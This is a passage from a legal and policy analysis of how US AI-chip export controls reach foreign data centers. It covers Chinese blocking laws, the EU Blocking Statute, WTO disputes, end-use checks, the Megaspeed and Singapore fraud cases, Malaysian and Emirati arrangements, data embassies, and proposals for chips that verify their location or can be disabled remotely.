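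Article 14 gives Chinese citizens and organizations a right to sue anyone who infringes their rights by carrying out an improper measure or helping with it. A Chinese court can order the defendant to stop and pay damages. Article 13 also lets the Ministry of Justice issue a prohibition order, which bars a particular company or person from carrying out the foreign measure. Anyone who violates the order risks fines and limits on trade, travel, government contracts and cross-border data transfers. On Zhao and Zhu's reading, a company that ignores only the general announcement faces lawsuits but no administrative penalty.

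Article 8 creates a Malicious Entity List of foreign organizations and people that promote or take part in implementing an improper measure. Chinese officials can freeze the Chinese assets of a company on the list, ban it from trade and investment in China, and forbid Chinese parties to deal with it. They can extend these restrictions to organizations that the company controls or helps run.

Lawyers and officials disagree about whom Beijing might list. Zhao and Zhu expect the list to contain mainly politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, not commercial companies. But in late November 2026, three US agencies issued a warning about six Chinese decrees (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). The agencies said that Beijing could list companies merely for following foreign rules it considers unjustified, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies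 at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). Article 8 supports the American reading better because it has no exception for businesses, though Zhao and Zhu may still prove right about how Beijing uses it.

### What China has blocked so far

China issued its first blocking order on May 2, 2026, under its 2021 rules, even though Decree 835 was already in force. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese refiners, including Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, over alleged dealings in Iranian oil. The Commerce Ministry ordered Chinese parties not to recognize, enforce or comply with those sanctions. The law firm Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also covers foreign nationals in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies.

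The Ministry of Justice first used Decree 835 on May 15, against part of a European Union investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. On August 19 it used the decree again, against part of an investigation into the online retailer JD.com. In both cases the European Commission was examining whether foreign subsidies had distorted competition in Europe, and Beijing objected to the Commission's demands for information held in China. CMS's lawyers point out that the August announcement targeted only "extensive and unnecessary" requests, rather than the whole investigation, and did not identify them.

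As of late August, CMS had found no prohibition order under Decree 835 and no entry on the Malicious Entity List. The American warning in November still reported only two uses of the decree, both against the EU. Squire Patton Boggs's *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* (2026) observes that Article 6 lets Beijing hold identifications in reserve. Beijing appears to be doing this for chips.

### The Huawei Ascend dispute

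China came closest to blocking a compute rule in May 2025, in a dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips. On May 13, the US Bureau of Industry and Security declared that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls.

The Bureau presumed that these chips resulted from a violation of US regulations, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without the necessary license. General Prohibition 10 of those regulations prohibits people from dealing with an item when they know that such a violation has occurred. A Malaysian company could therefore break US law by running a Chinese chip bought from a Chinese supplier.

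Within a week the Bureau removed "anywhere in the world" from its press release. It kept the guidance itself, which warned that using the chips "risks violating U.S. export controls", as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens 'Legal' Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* reports. The revised press release was less provocative but did little to change the legal position of anyone using the chips.

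On May 21 China's Commerce Ministry responded that any organization or individual that implemented the US restrictions, or helped to enforce them, risked violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, and would bear the legal consequences, according to *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025). Article 12 of that law forbids people to implement discriminatory foreign restrictions against Chinese parties and lets the victims sue. White & Case's lawyers knew of only one publicly reported lawsuit under it. The ministry was threatening to use existing law and did not create a new blocking order. The Bureau had changed its wording before the ministry's warning, so the warning cannot explain that change.

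China's response to the November 2026 remote-access rule was milder. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". Chinese officials and lawyers use the same phrase for the measures that Decree 835 targets, so formally identifying the rule under the decree would fit the ministries' position.

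Neither reported statement told companies to disobey the rule, though. The Commerce Ministry also asked for talks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, notes that the two presidents were about to meet and that a trade truce was due to end in January. Both events gave Beijing a reason to keep the threat vague.

### The Singaporean owner's position

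The Singaporean owner of the 1,000-chip cluster in Malaysia now has to consider both governments. If its lease to the Chinese developer was already running when the American rule took effect, the lease needs a US license by February 17, 2027.

| Owner's choice | Likely American response | Possible Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full lease without a license | Restrictions on future chips, possible penalties | None |
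| Get a US license | None | Probably none, since the lease continues |
| Reduce the lease to 700 chips | None if the sites are not linked and the owner has no other such customer | The developer may claim damages for the other 300 |
| End the lease | None | The developer may sue, and Beijing may restrict the owner's business with China |

No announced Chinese ban currently stops the owner from ending the lease. But the developer could try a claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, on the theory behind the ministry's warning about Ascend chips. The Commerce Ministry's *Announcement No. 24* (2026), a supply-chain rule that doesn't depend on Decree 835, also allows the ministry to investigate foreign companies that break off normal transactions with Chinese parties contrary to market principles. If the ministry finds real or threatened damage to China's supply chains, it can bar the company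 from trading with China or investing there. Ending one lease of 1,000 chips would be very unlikely to cause such damage, but a large cloud company that cut off all its Chinese customers might.

A future order against the US rule would probably not rest on Decree 835 either. Zhao and Zhu explain that under Article 19, the 2021 rules apply first in cases about trade between Chinese parties and a third country. Trade between a Singaporean owner and a Chinese customer would be such a case. The refiner order under those rules bound only Chinese parties and people or companies in China, so a similar chip order would not directly bind an owner with no presence there. But Debevoise's lawyers believe it would give Chinese parties grounds to sue foreign companies as well.

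If the developer signed the lease through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, the direct victim is a Singaporean company. Only Chinese citizens and organizations can sue, so the parent company in China would have to show that it suffered a loss of its own. A judgment in its favor would seriously threaten an owner with bank accounts or customers in China, but an owner with neither could lose in Shanghai and pay nothing unless a court elsewhere enforced the judgment.

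The developer could also sue in Singapore for breach of the lease. Common-law courts generally excuse a party from a contract that has become illegal under the law of the place of performance, a rule from the English case *Ralli Brothers* (1920). Here that place is Malaysia, and Malaysian law does not forbid the lease. The owner would therefore want a clause that lets it suspend service when US export law requires a license.

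### How courts and companies resolve such conflicts

Courts sometimes yield to another state's law out of comity, the respect they show foreign governments. US law also recognizes a defense of foreign compulsion, for defendants whose own government forced them to act. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for allegedly fixing export prices, and a trial court ordered the manufacturers to pay about $147 million. In 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed on comity grounds, because Chinese law had required the manufacturers to coordinate their prices.

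American courts have been less willing to defer to foreign blocking laws. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing documents to foreign courts did not prevent American judges from demanding them. In 2001 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to dismiss charges over sales to Cuba, even though the defendants cited Canadian and British blocking laws. A blocking law may forbid a company to obey an embargo but not require it to make any particular sale, so the company can often satisfy both governments by declining the sale for other reasons.

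Comity would not help the Singaporean owner much. The Bureau can refuse a license without asking a court to balance American and Chinese interests, and the owner has little chance of persuading a judge to overturn the refusal.

Companies therefore usually ask one of the governments for permission. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans while a US investment fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the European blocking law. The bank then obtained a US exemption and restored the accounts, which ended the conflict. If companies can't get permission, many leave the smaller market. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018 after failing to get a US waiver, although European law forbade it to comply with the sanctions.

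White & Case's lawyers recommend reviewing the clauses on sanctions, information sharing and termination in new contracts. A contract can exempt a party from obligations that would violate its local law, or place the risk of a conflict on the other party. These terms determine which party bears the loss, but they do not stop either government from imposing a penalty.

### The EU Blocking Statute

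The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, after the United States passed laws penalizing foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Unlike China's rules, the statute applies only to laws named in an annex. European companies and residents may not comply with those laws, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. A company harmed by those laws can recover its losses from whoever caused them, and member states set the penalties for violating the statute. The Commission can authorize compliance if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage the company or the Union.

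The annex to the EU blocking statute, as amended in 2018 after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, covers American measures on Cuba and Iran. Its only export control is a ban on re-exporting certain American goods to Iran. It does not include the Export Administration Regulations themselves or any American restriction on chips for China. A Dutch data center owner who ends a Chinese tenant's lease to comply with American chip rules therefore does not violate the statute. The Commission could propose adding those rules to the annex, but the European Parliament or the member states could object.

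The leading judgment on the statute is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland had canceled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch soon after the United States put the bank back on a sanctions list. Telekom's parent group, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The European Court of Justice held that the statute's ban on complying with the sanctions applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply.

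The Court also accepted that a company may normally cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was complying with a listed US law, it must prove another motive. If it can't, a national court can annul the cancellation after weighing the harm to the company and whether it asked the Commission for an exemption. Citing a purely commercial reason is therefore riskier than it was for Total, but the ruling helps a customer only if the foreign law is in the annex.

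### The Siberian pipeline

Governments have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to carry out trade that a foreign rule forbade, as in the 1982 dispute over Reagan's controls on equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline. European manufacturers had contracts to supply turbines and compressors, some with American parts that were already in Europe.

In early August, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid four companies from complying with the US ban. One of them, John Brown Engineering, was building turbines with General Electric rotors. Later that month, France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. The company shipped them, and the United States immediately cut it off from American goods. John Brown also delivered turbines and received a similar penalty.

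Reagan lifted the controls on November 13, less than five months after extending them to foreign companies. The administration said that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied being part of any agreement. Reagan was under pressure partly because American manufacturers were losing business. But enforcing the ban would also have meant punishing important companies in Britain and France, whose governments had ordered them to disobey it.

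Unlike the owner in Singapore, the European companies had their governments' open support and a French manufacturer that could make the critical rotors under license. The owner can keep running any H100s it already has, much as John Brown could use the rotors in its possession, but it has no comparable supplier for the next generation of chips. An order from Singapore or Malaysia to continue the lease would give it a stronger legal excuse but would not solve the supply problem. A joint response by several chip-importing countries would be harder for Washington to ignore, especially if it included the Netherlands or Japan, which make essential chip-making equipment.

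### The WTO and the security exception

China has also challenged the American rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On December 12, 2022, it opened case DS615 against the October 2022 US controls on chips and related equipment. The main trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids governments from restricting exports by means other than taxes, such as restrictive licenses, and requires them to treat trading partners equally. Special licensing for China is hard to reconcile with either rule unless an exception applies.

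The United States replied that national security questions are not suitable for WTO dispute settlement. GATT Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action falls into certain categories. The two categories relevant to chips cover trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and action taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

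The United States argues that each WTO member decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, and Russia won. Three days before China filed DS615, another panel rejected the American security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs because it found no sufficiently serious emergency.

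The United States would have a better case on chips than it had on steel, because armies use advanced chips and the category for military supplies does not require an emergency. The United States would have more difficulty defending a rule that covers a Malaysian data center serving an ordinary commercial developer. A panel would have to decide how closely the trade must be connected to an army, and how much of that question the United States can decide for itself.

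DS615 may never resolve this question. Two years after filing it, China had not asked for a panel. To challenge the 2026 remote-access rule, China would need to broaden the case or start another, and Malaysia or Singapore could bring a case of its own. But a losing government can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members. The United States appealed the steel ruling in January 2023, so that ruling is not binding.

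Even a final victory would be of limited use to the company that lost its chips. The WTO decides disputes between governments, and its normal remedy is to tell the losing government to change its measure. If that government refuses, the winning government can get permission to retaliate with trade restrictions. The company would receive no damages for the months its cluster stood idle.

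## Inspecting and prosecuting on another state's territory

A license requirement is hard to enforce without evidence, and most of the evidence about a chip in Malaysia is also there: the server, the customer records and the employees who know who rents the chip. Under the *Lotus* judgment, American officials need the Malaysian government's consent to search a data center there or arrest its manager.

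### Searches, arrests and extradition

Interviewing a witness for a criminal case is also an official act, and some states punish foreigners who do it without permission. Under Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code, an American agent who took a statement in Zurich for a US prosecution without Swiss approval could go to prison. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without approval from Chinese authorities, so even a company that wants to help may not be allowed to.

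Investigators can ask the host state for legal assistance, in which case its own police carry out the search. They can also use their powers at home. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can order a cloud company within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. They could get the customer records of an American company's data center in Malaysia this way, but not those of a Malaysian competitor with no American business.

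To try a suspect who is abroad, a government normally requests extradition. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which can be an obstacle in export control cases because few host states have the same controls. The issue arose in Canada after police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors alleged that Meng had misled HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, exposing the bank to penalties under US sanctions that Canada did not share. In 2020 a Canadian judge let the case proceed because deceiving a bank could also be fraud in Canada. China had meanwhile detained two Canadians, and released them only when Meng went home in September 2021 after a deal with the prosecutors.

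Some courts will try a suspect even if the arrest violated another state's sovereignty. In 1990, men paid by US drug agents abducted Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a doctor, from Guadalajara and flew him to Texas. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the abduction did not prevent American courts from trying him, despite Mexico's protests. The ruling did not make the abduction lawful under international law.

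American chip prosecutions mostly involve people whom American police can reach. In a joint statement on November 16, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes several of these cases. Two Chinese nationals allegedly used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million worth of chips, a smuggling network allegedly relabeled chips in American warehouses. A foreign data center owner who never visits the United States is much harder to prosecute.

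### American end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security uses end-use checks to see what has happened to goods abroad. In a pre-license check, officials examine a proposed buyer before the Bureau decides on a license. In a post-shipment verification, officials visit the buyer after delivery to see whether the goods are there and are being used as the paperwork states. The Bureau's export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carry out many of these checks, and visiting agents and embassy commercial staff do others.

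The Bureau had about a dozen such officers abroad in 2024, and it completed roughly 1,500 checks in the 2023 fiscal year, then a record. Those checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. For years, one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so most chip buyers in the region could expect never to be inspected. Congress has since raised the Bureau's budget for the 2026 fiscal year by 23 percent and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster.

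The officer has no warrant and needs the host government's permission, or at least its tolerance, as well as the company's cooperation. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster advise data center operators to require cooperation with end-use checks in their customer contracts. Such a clause secures the customer's consent in advance but cannot replace the host government's.

In 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters that set out how checks in China would work and gave the Chinese government a formal role. The Commerce Department requests a visit, and the Chinese ministry arranges it and sends officials along. The ministry can therefore stop a check by not scheduling it, and for a long period before late 2022 it scheduled almost none.

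The Bureau responded in October 2022 with a policy aimed at host governments that block checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the Bureau begins the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which bars exporters from using license exceptions for sales to it. After another 60 days without a check, the Bureau begins moving the company to the Entity List. In December 2022 the Bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List for this reason. The Chinese government had begun to allow checks again, and the Bureau removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List that month.

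This policy can punish a company for its government's decision to block an inspection, even if the company's managers would willingly allow one. The Bureau argues that it cannot trust an end user it cannot check. The policy is on firm legal ground because it only restricts American exports and does not send inspectors into China without permission. Its effect depends on how much the host government values the trade. China had a lot of trade to lose in 2022, whereas Russia had less because it was already under sweeping sanctions.

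An end-use check is also better at finding missing servers than at finding prohibited users. An officer can count the racks in a Malaysian data center and compare serial numbers with the invoices. To determine whether a Chinese developer is using those racks remotely, as the November 2026 rule requires, the officer needs leases, ownership records and perhaps access logs, and the operator can withhold or falsify any of these.

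### Megaspeed and the Singapore fraud case

Singapore has had to decide how much of this work to allow and how much to do itself. On June 24, 2025, American officials carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice call the visit an "enforcement action" conducted with Singaporean law enforcement, in which agents interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. But the Singaporean Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) calls it a voluntary check at which Huang was present, and says that Singapore's police interviewed her separately that day.

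By Singapore's account, the Americans inspected by consent, while its own police used compulsion when they impounded Huang's passport under Singapore's criminal procedure code. The police had opened their investigation in February 2025, before they knew of any American interest in Megaspeed. They suspected that companies had made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and possibly beyond.

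The police then ran into the same territorial limit as the Americans. They could not compel Super Micro, an American server supplier, to produce the records they wanted. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the police repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help from July 2025 and received little. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, returned the passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

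In a separate prosecution that has gone further, Singapore charged three men, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, with fraud by false representation in February 2025. They allegedly lied about who would be the end user of servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus (ChinaTechNews, *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, 2026). Prosecutors also charged four companies in July 2026, and police had seized assets worth S$56 million (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

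The latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on November 13, 2026. Police say that two companies linked to Shi acquired 917 servers from one of the accused firms in 41 transactions, and that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. These charges brought the number of defendants to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). No verdict had been reported, and as of July the first four individuals had not entered pleas.

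The alleged crime is lying to a seller, which is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. American export law matters only because it gives Dell and Super Micro a reason to ask who the end user is. Singapore can therefore punish much of the deception that chip smuggling requires without enforcing American export licenses. But this approach doesn't work when nobody lies. A Singaporean company that openly rents chips to a Chinese developer has deceived no one, even if the lease lacks a US license.

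On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The next day, Singapore's prime minister said that the government does not enforce American export controls but was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Straits Times). If the mechanism means regular American checks with Singapore's permission, it would be compatible with the *Lotus* judgment. Giving American agents coercive powers would go much further, and nothing in the prime minister's remarks suggests that Singapore has offered to do so.

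### Malaysia's permit and the five governments' responses

Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its own Strategic Trade Act 2010 for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The trade ministry invoked the act's catch-all provision, which covers goods not on the official control list, and required 30 days' notice. It said the step closed a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

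Malaysia's permit requirement makes some smuggling of American chips an offense under Malaysian law, so Malaysian customs officers can stop the shipment and the courts can try the smuggler. The requirement applies only when a chip leaves the country or passes through it. The owner of a server in Johor, the southern state with many of Malaysia's large data centers, can rent it to a Chinese developer without a permit as long as the server stays in the country.

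Malaysia may now fill this gap too. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law would let Malaysian inspectors demand the leases and logs that an American officer can only request, though the inspectors might not share them with Washington.

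Four days later, the United States announced its license requirement for five countries. Johari, the minister, said operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has good reason to avoid a dispute over future chips. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked how the rule treats services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). After the Megaspeed listings, it prepared an advisory for operators (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

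Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The prime minister offered to facilitate American checks and played down the effect on trade. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of its chips were in use there, because most goods billed to Singapore go straight to other countries (Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). On November 17 the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for access.

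The public record is thinner for Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) focused on higher costs and American cloud companies' advantage rather than on any government position. Official responses from Indonesia and Brazil are harder to find.

A government's acceptance of Washington's jurisdiction would be stronger evidence under international law that the jurisdiction is lawful than a company's compliance, but these responses do not clearly amount to acceptance. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has said that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", and telling companies to take a foreign rule into account falls well short of conceding that the rule binds them. Johari's advice to comply is closer to a concession, though it could equally be commercial advice to an industry that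 needs more chips.

### The US–Malaysia trade agreement

A treaty can make such cooperation mandatory. On October 26, 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Malaysia promised to open its markets further. In return, the United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and exempted some products.

The agreement has two important clauses on economic security. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for doing so. Article 5.2, which matters more for chips, commits Malaysia to cooperate on controlling sensitive technology, align itself with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Malaysian officials would do the enforcing under Malaysian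 statutes, but the United States would largely determine what they enforce.

Critics in Malaysia called this a surrender of sovereignty. Former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad accused the government of giving away the country's independence, and opposition politicians warned that Malaysia might have to join American measures against China, its largest trading partner. Beijing also expressed "grave concerns". Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, replied that Article 5.1 applies only to a "shared" security concern, that Malaysia would act through its own laws, and that it could leave the agreement.

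A state does exercise its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, as the defenders argue, and the word "shared" gives Malaysia room to refuse under Article 5.1. The word helps less under Article 5.2, where Malaysia's duty to align extends to controls that the United States adopts alone. Malaysia has the right to leave the treaty, but leaving would put its tariff terms at risk.

Economic pressure does not make such a treaty invalid. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force, but the states negotiating the convention in 1969 declined to extend that rule to economic coercion, which they condemned in a separate declaration. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar on Völkerrechtsblog, makes a related complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chips for most countries and let a government double its cap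 by agreeing to align its export controls with American security standards. Governments had no international forum in which to contest their classification and no right to an explanation. The United States has abandoned the caps, but the five countries in the new rule are in much the same position.

The Malaysian agreement's legal force is doubtful. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments completed their domestic procedures and exchanged notices. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorize them, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for making concessions. The July 2025 permit is a safer basis for enforcement because it is ordinary Malaysian law and doesn't depend on the agreement.

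### Security terms in the United Arab Emirates

The United States has used access to chips to tie the Emirates to its controls. In May 2025 the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, largely for use by American cloud companies. The Emirates promised to align their national security rules further with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The governments have not published the full terms.

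Delivering the chips in stages gives Washington its main means of enforcement. If G42 refused an inspection or let a forbidden customer in, the Commerce Department could withhold the next shipment. US courts also have jurisdiction over the American companies operating on the campus, so investigators can demand their records without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi. But only Emirati authorities can seize a server there or arrest a technician. The arrangement would be weakest if the Emirates decided they had enough chips or found another supplier.

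The Emirati deal requires less of the host's legislature than the Malaysian agreement does, and more of the companies that run the buildings. That makes it quicker to enforce, but outsiders have no text they can use to judge whether either side is complying.

### Data embassies

Some proposals go further and set aside much of the host country's law. A data embassy is a data center in one country that has some of the legal protections of a foreign embassy. Estonia made the first data embassy agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 to protect backup copies of its state records from invasion and cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission. The site stores government data and was not intended for training commercial AI models.

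Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, is much broader and would allow three kinds of hub.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | The foreign state's, with privileges and immunities set by a bilateral agreement |
| Extended | Customers of an operator approved by a foreign government | The foreign state's, within limits set by a bilateral agreement |
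| Virtual | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | A designated foreign state's, for the customers' content |

The draft aims to attract governments and companies that want cheap Saudi energy but don't want Saudi courts to have access to their data. This could make compute rules hard to enforce, because the state whose law applies may be unable to send police into Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia may have promised not to intervene.

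Suppose France keeps 50,000 chips in a private hub near Riyadh. French law would apply inside, and the French government could inspect the machines because it controls them. But the hub, like an embassy, would remain the host's territory. An embassy's protection keeps the host's officials out but does not give the guest state police powers. If a Saudi technician broke a French limit on training runs, French police could not arrest the technician in Riyadh without Saudi Arabia's consent.

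A state can grant another state such powers on its territory. For the Lockerbie bombing trial, which began in 2000, the Netherlands let a Scottish court sit at Camp Zeist, a former air base, under Scots law and with Scottish police inside the premises. That arrangement required a dedicated treaty for a single trial. Saudi Arabia would have to make a similar grant for a guest state to enforce a compute rule fully inside a hub.

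Enforcement is harder for the guest state in an extended hub because a private operator runs the machines. The guest state can fine the operator at home or withdraw its approval, but it cannot order its own staff to switch the cluster off. In a virtual hub, a designated foreign state's law covers customers' content. A cap on the number of chips or the size of a training run concerns the machines more than the content, so Saudi law would probably still govern it, unless the designated state's courts read "content" broadly.

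American export law would continue to apply to the chips in all three, because a building's immunity does not change where the chips came from. But an end-use check in the private hub would need France's permission to enter as well as Saudi Arabia's permission to operate in the country. An international inspector would need the same two permissions, and if France were bound by a compute treaty and Saudi Arabia were not, each government could blame the other for the lack of access.

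Saudi Arabia could still cut off the hub's electricity and network connections, which come from outside the building. This would stop a forbidden training run without anyone entering the hub. It would also stop every lawful job on the same machines, and would probably breach the agreement that led France to put its chips there.

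## Chips that report their location or can be disabled from abroad

Cutting the power to a data center requires the host state's cooperation. A chip that stops working without a code from abroad would let a foreign government shut down the machines without that cooperation, and a chip that reports its location could make some inspections unnecessary. Location reporting already exists in products, while government-controlled shutdown of AI chips is still a proposal. Shutdown is also the harder legal problem, because one government would be stopping people from using their own property on another state's territory.

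### How the features work

Engineers can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from no more than 600 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

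Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For example, a computer in Johor could use the key to respond to the servers, making a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor.

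Chips can also sign reports about their own state, a process called attestation. Nvidia fuses a key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can use it to prove to another computer that it is running approved firmware (built-in software). This protects cloud customers who share machines with strangers, but offers much less protection against an owner who takes the chip apart in a laboratory.

An operating license goes further because it controls whether the chip works. The chip accepts a signed digital license for a set period or amount of computation, and slows down or stops if nobody renews it. In a scheme described by the research organization RAND, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each able to block an essential function. According to Ansari's figures, 10,000 such circuits would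 take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

Intel already uses digital licenses to unlock features of some processors, but no AI chip on the market is known to stop working when a government-issued license expires. No chip yet keeps a count of its own training computation that a hostile owner couldn't alter.

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection is in the top category, and software that checks location is one step below. The mechanisms a compute treaty would need most still need research: tamper-resistant counting of computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. By one estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and another four years to deploy it widely enough.

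Ansari took the ratings from published work and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed, so the ratings may understate what chipmakers can do. But Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That access again depends on the host state's consent.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Reuters reported earlier that one of its sponsors, the Democratic congressman and former physicist Bill Foster, had planned to go further by preventing unlicensed chips from booting.

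*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a milder draft. That draft did not require kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the remote slowing of chips to a later study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips. Like the existing export rules, the requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be built into the chip or its software, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who expects an audit can move smuggled chips beforehand. An audit by American officials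 would also need the host government's permission, whereas a chip that responds to a server could be checked without anyone entering the building.

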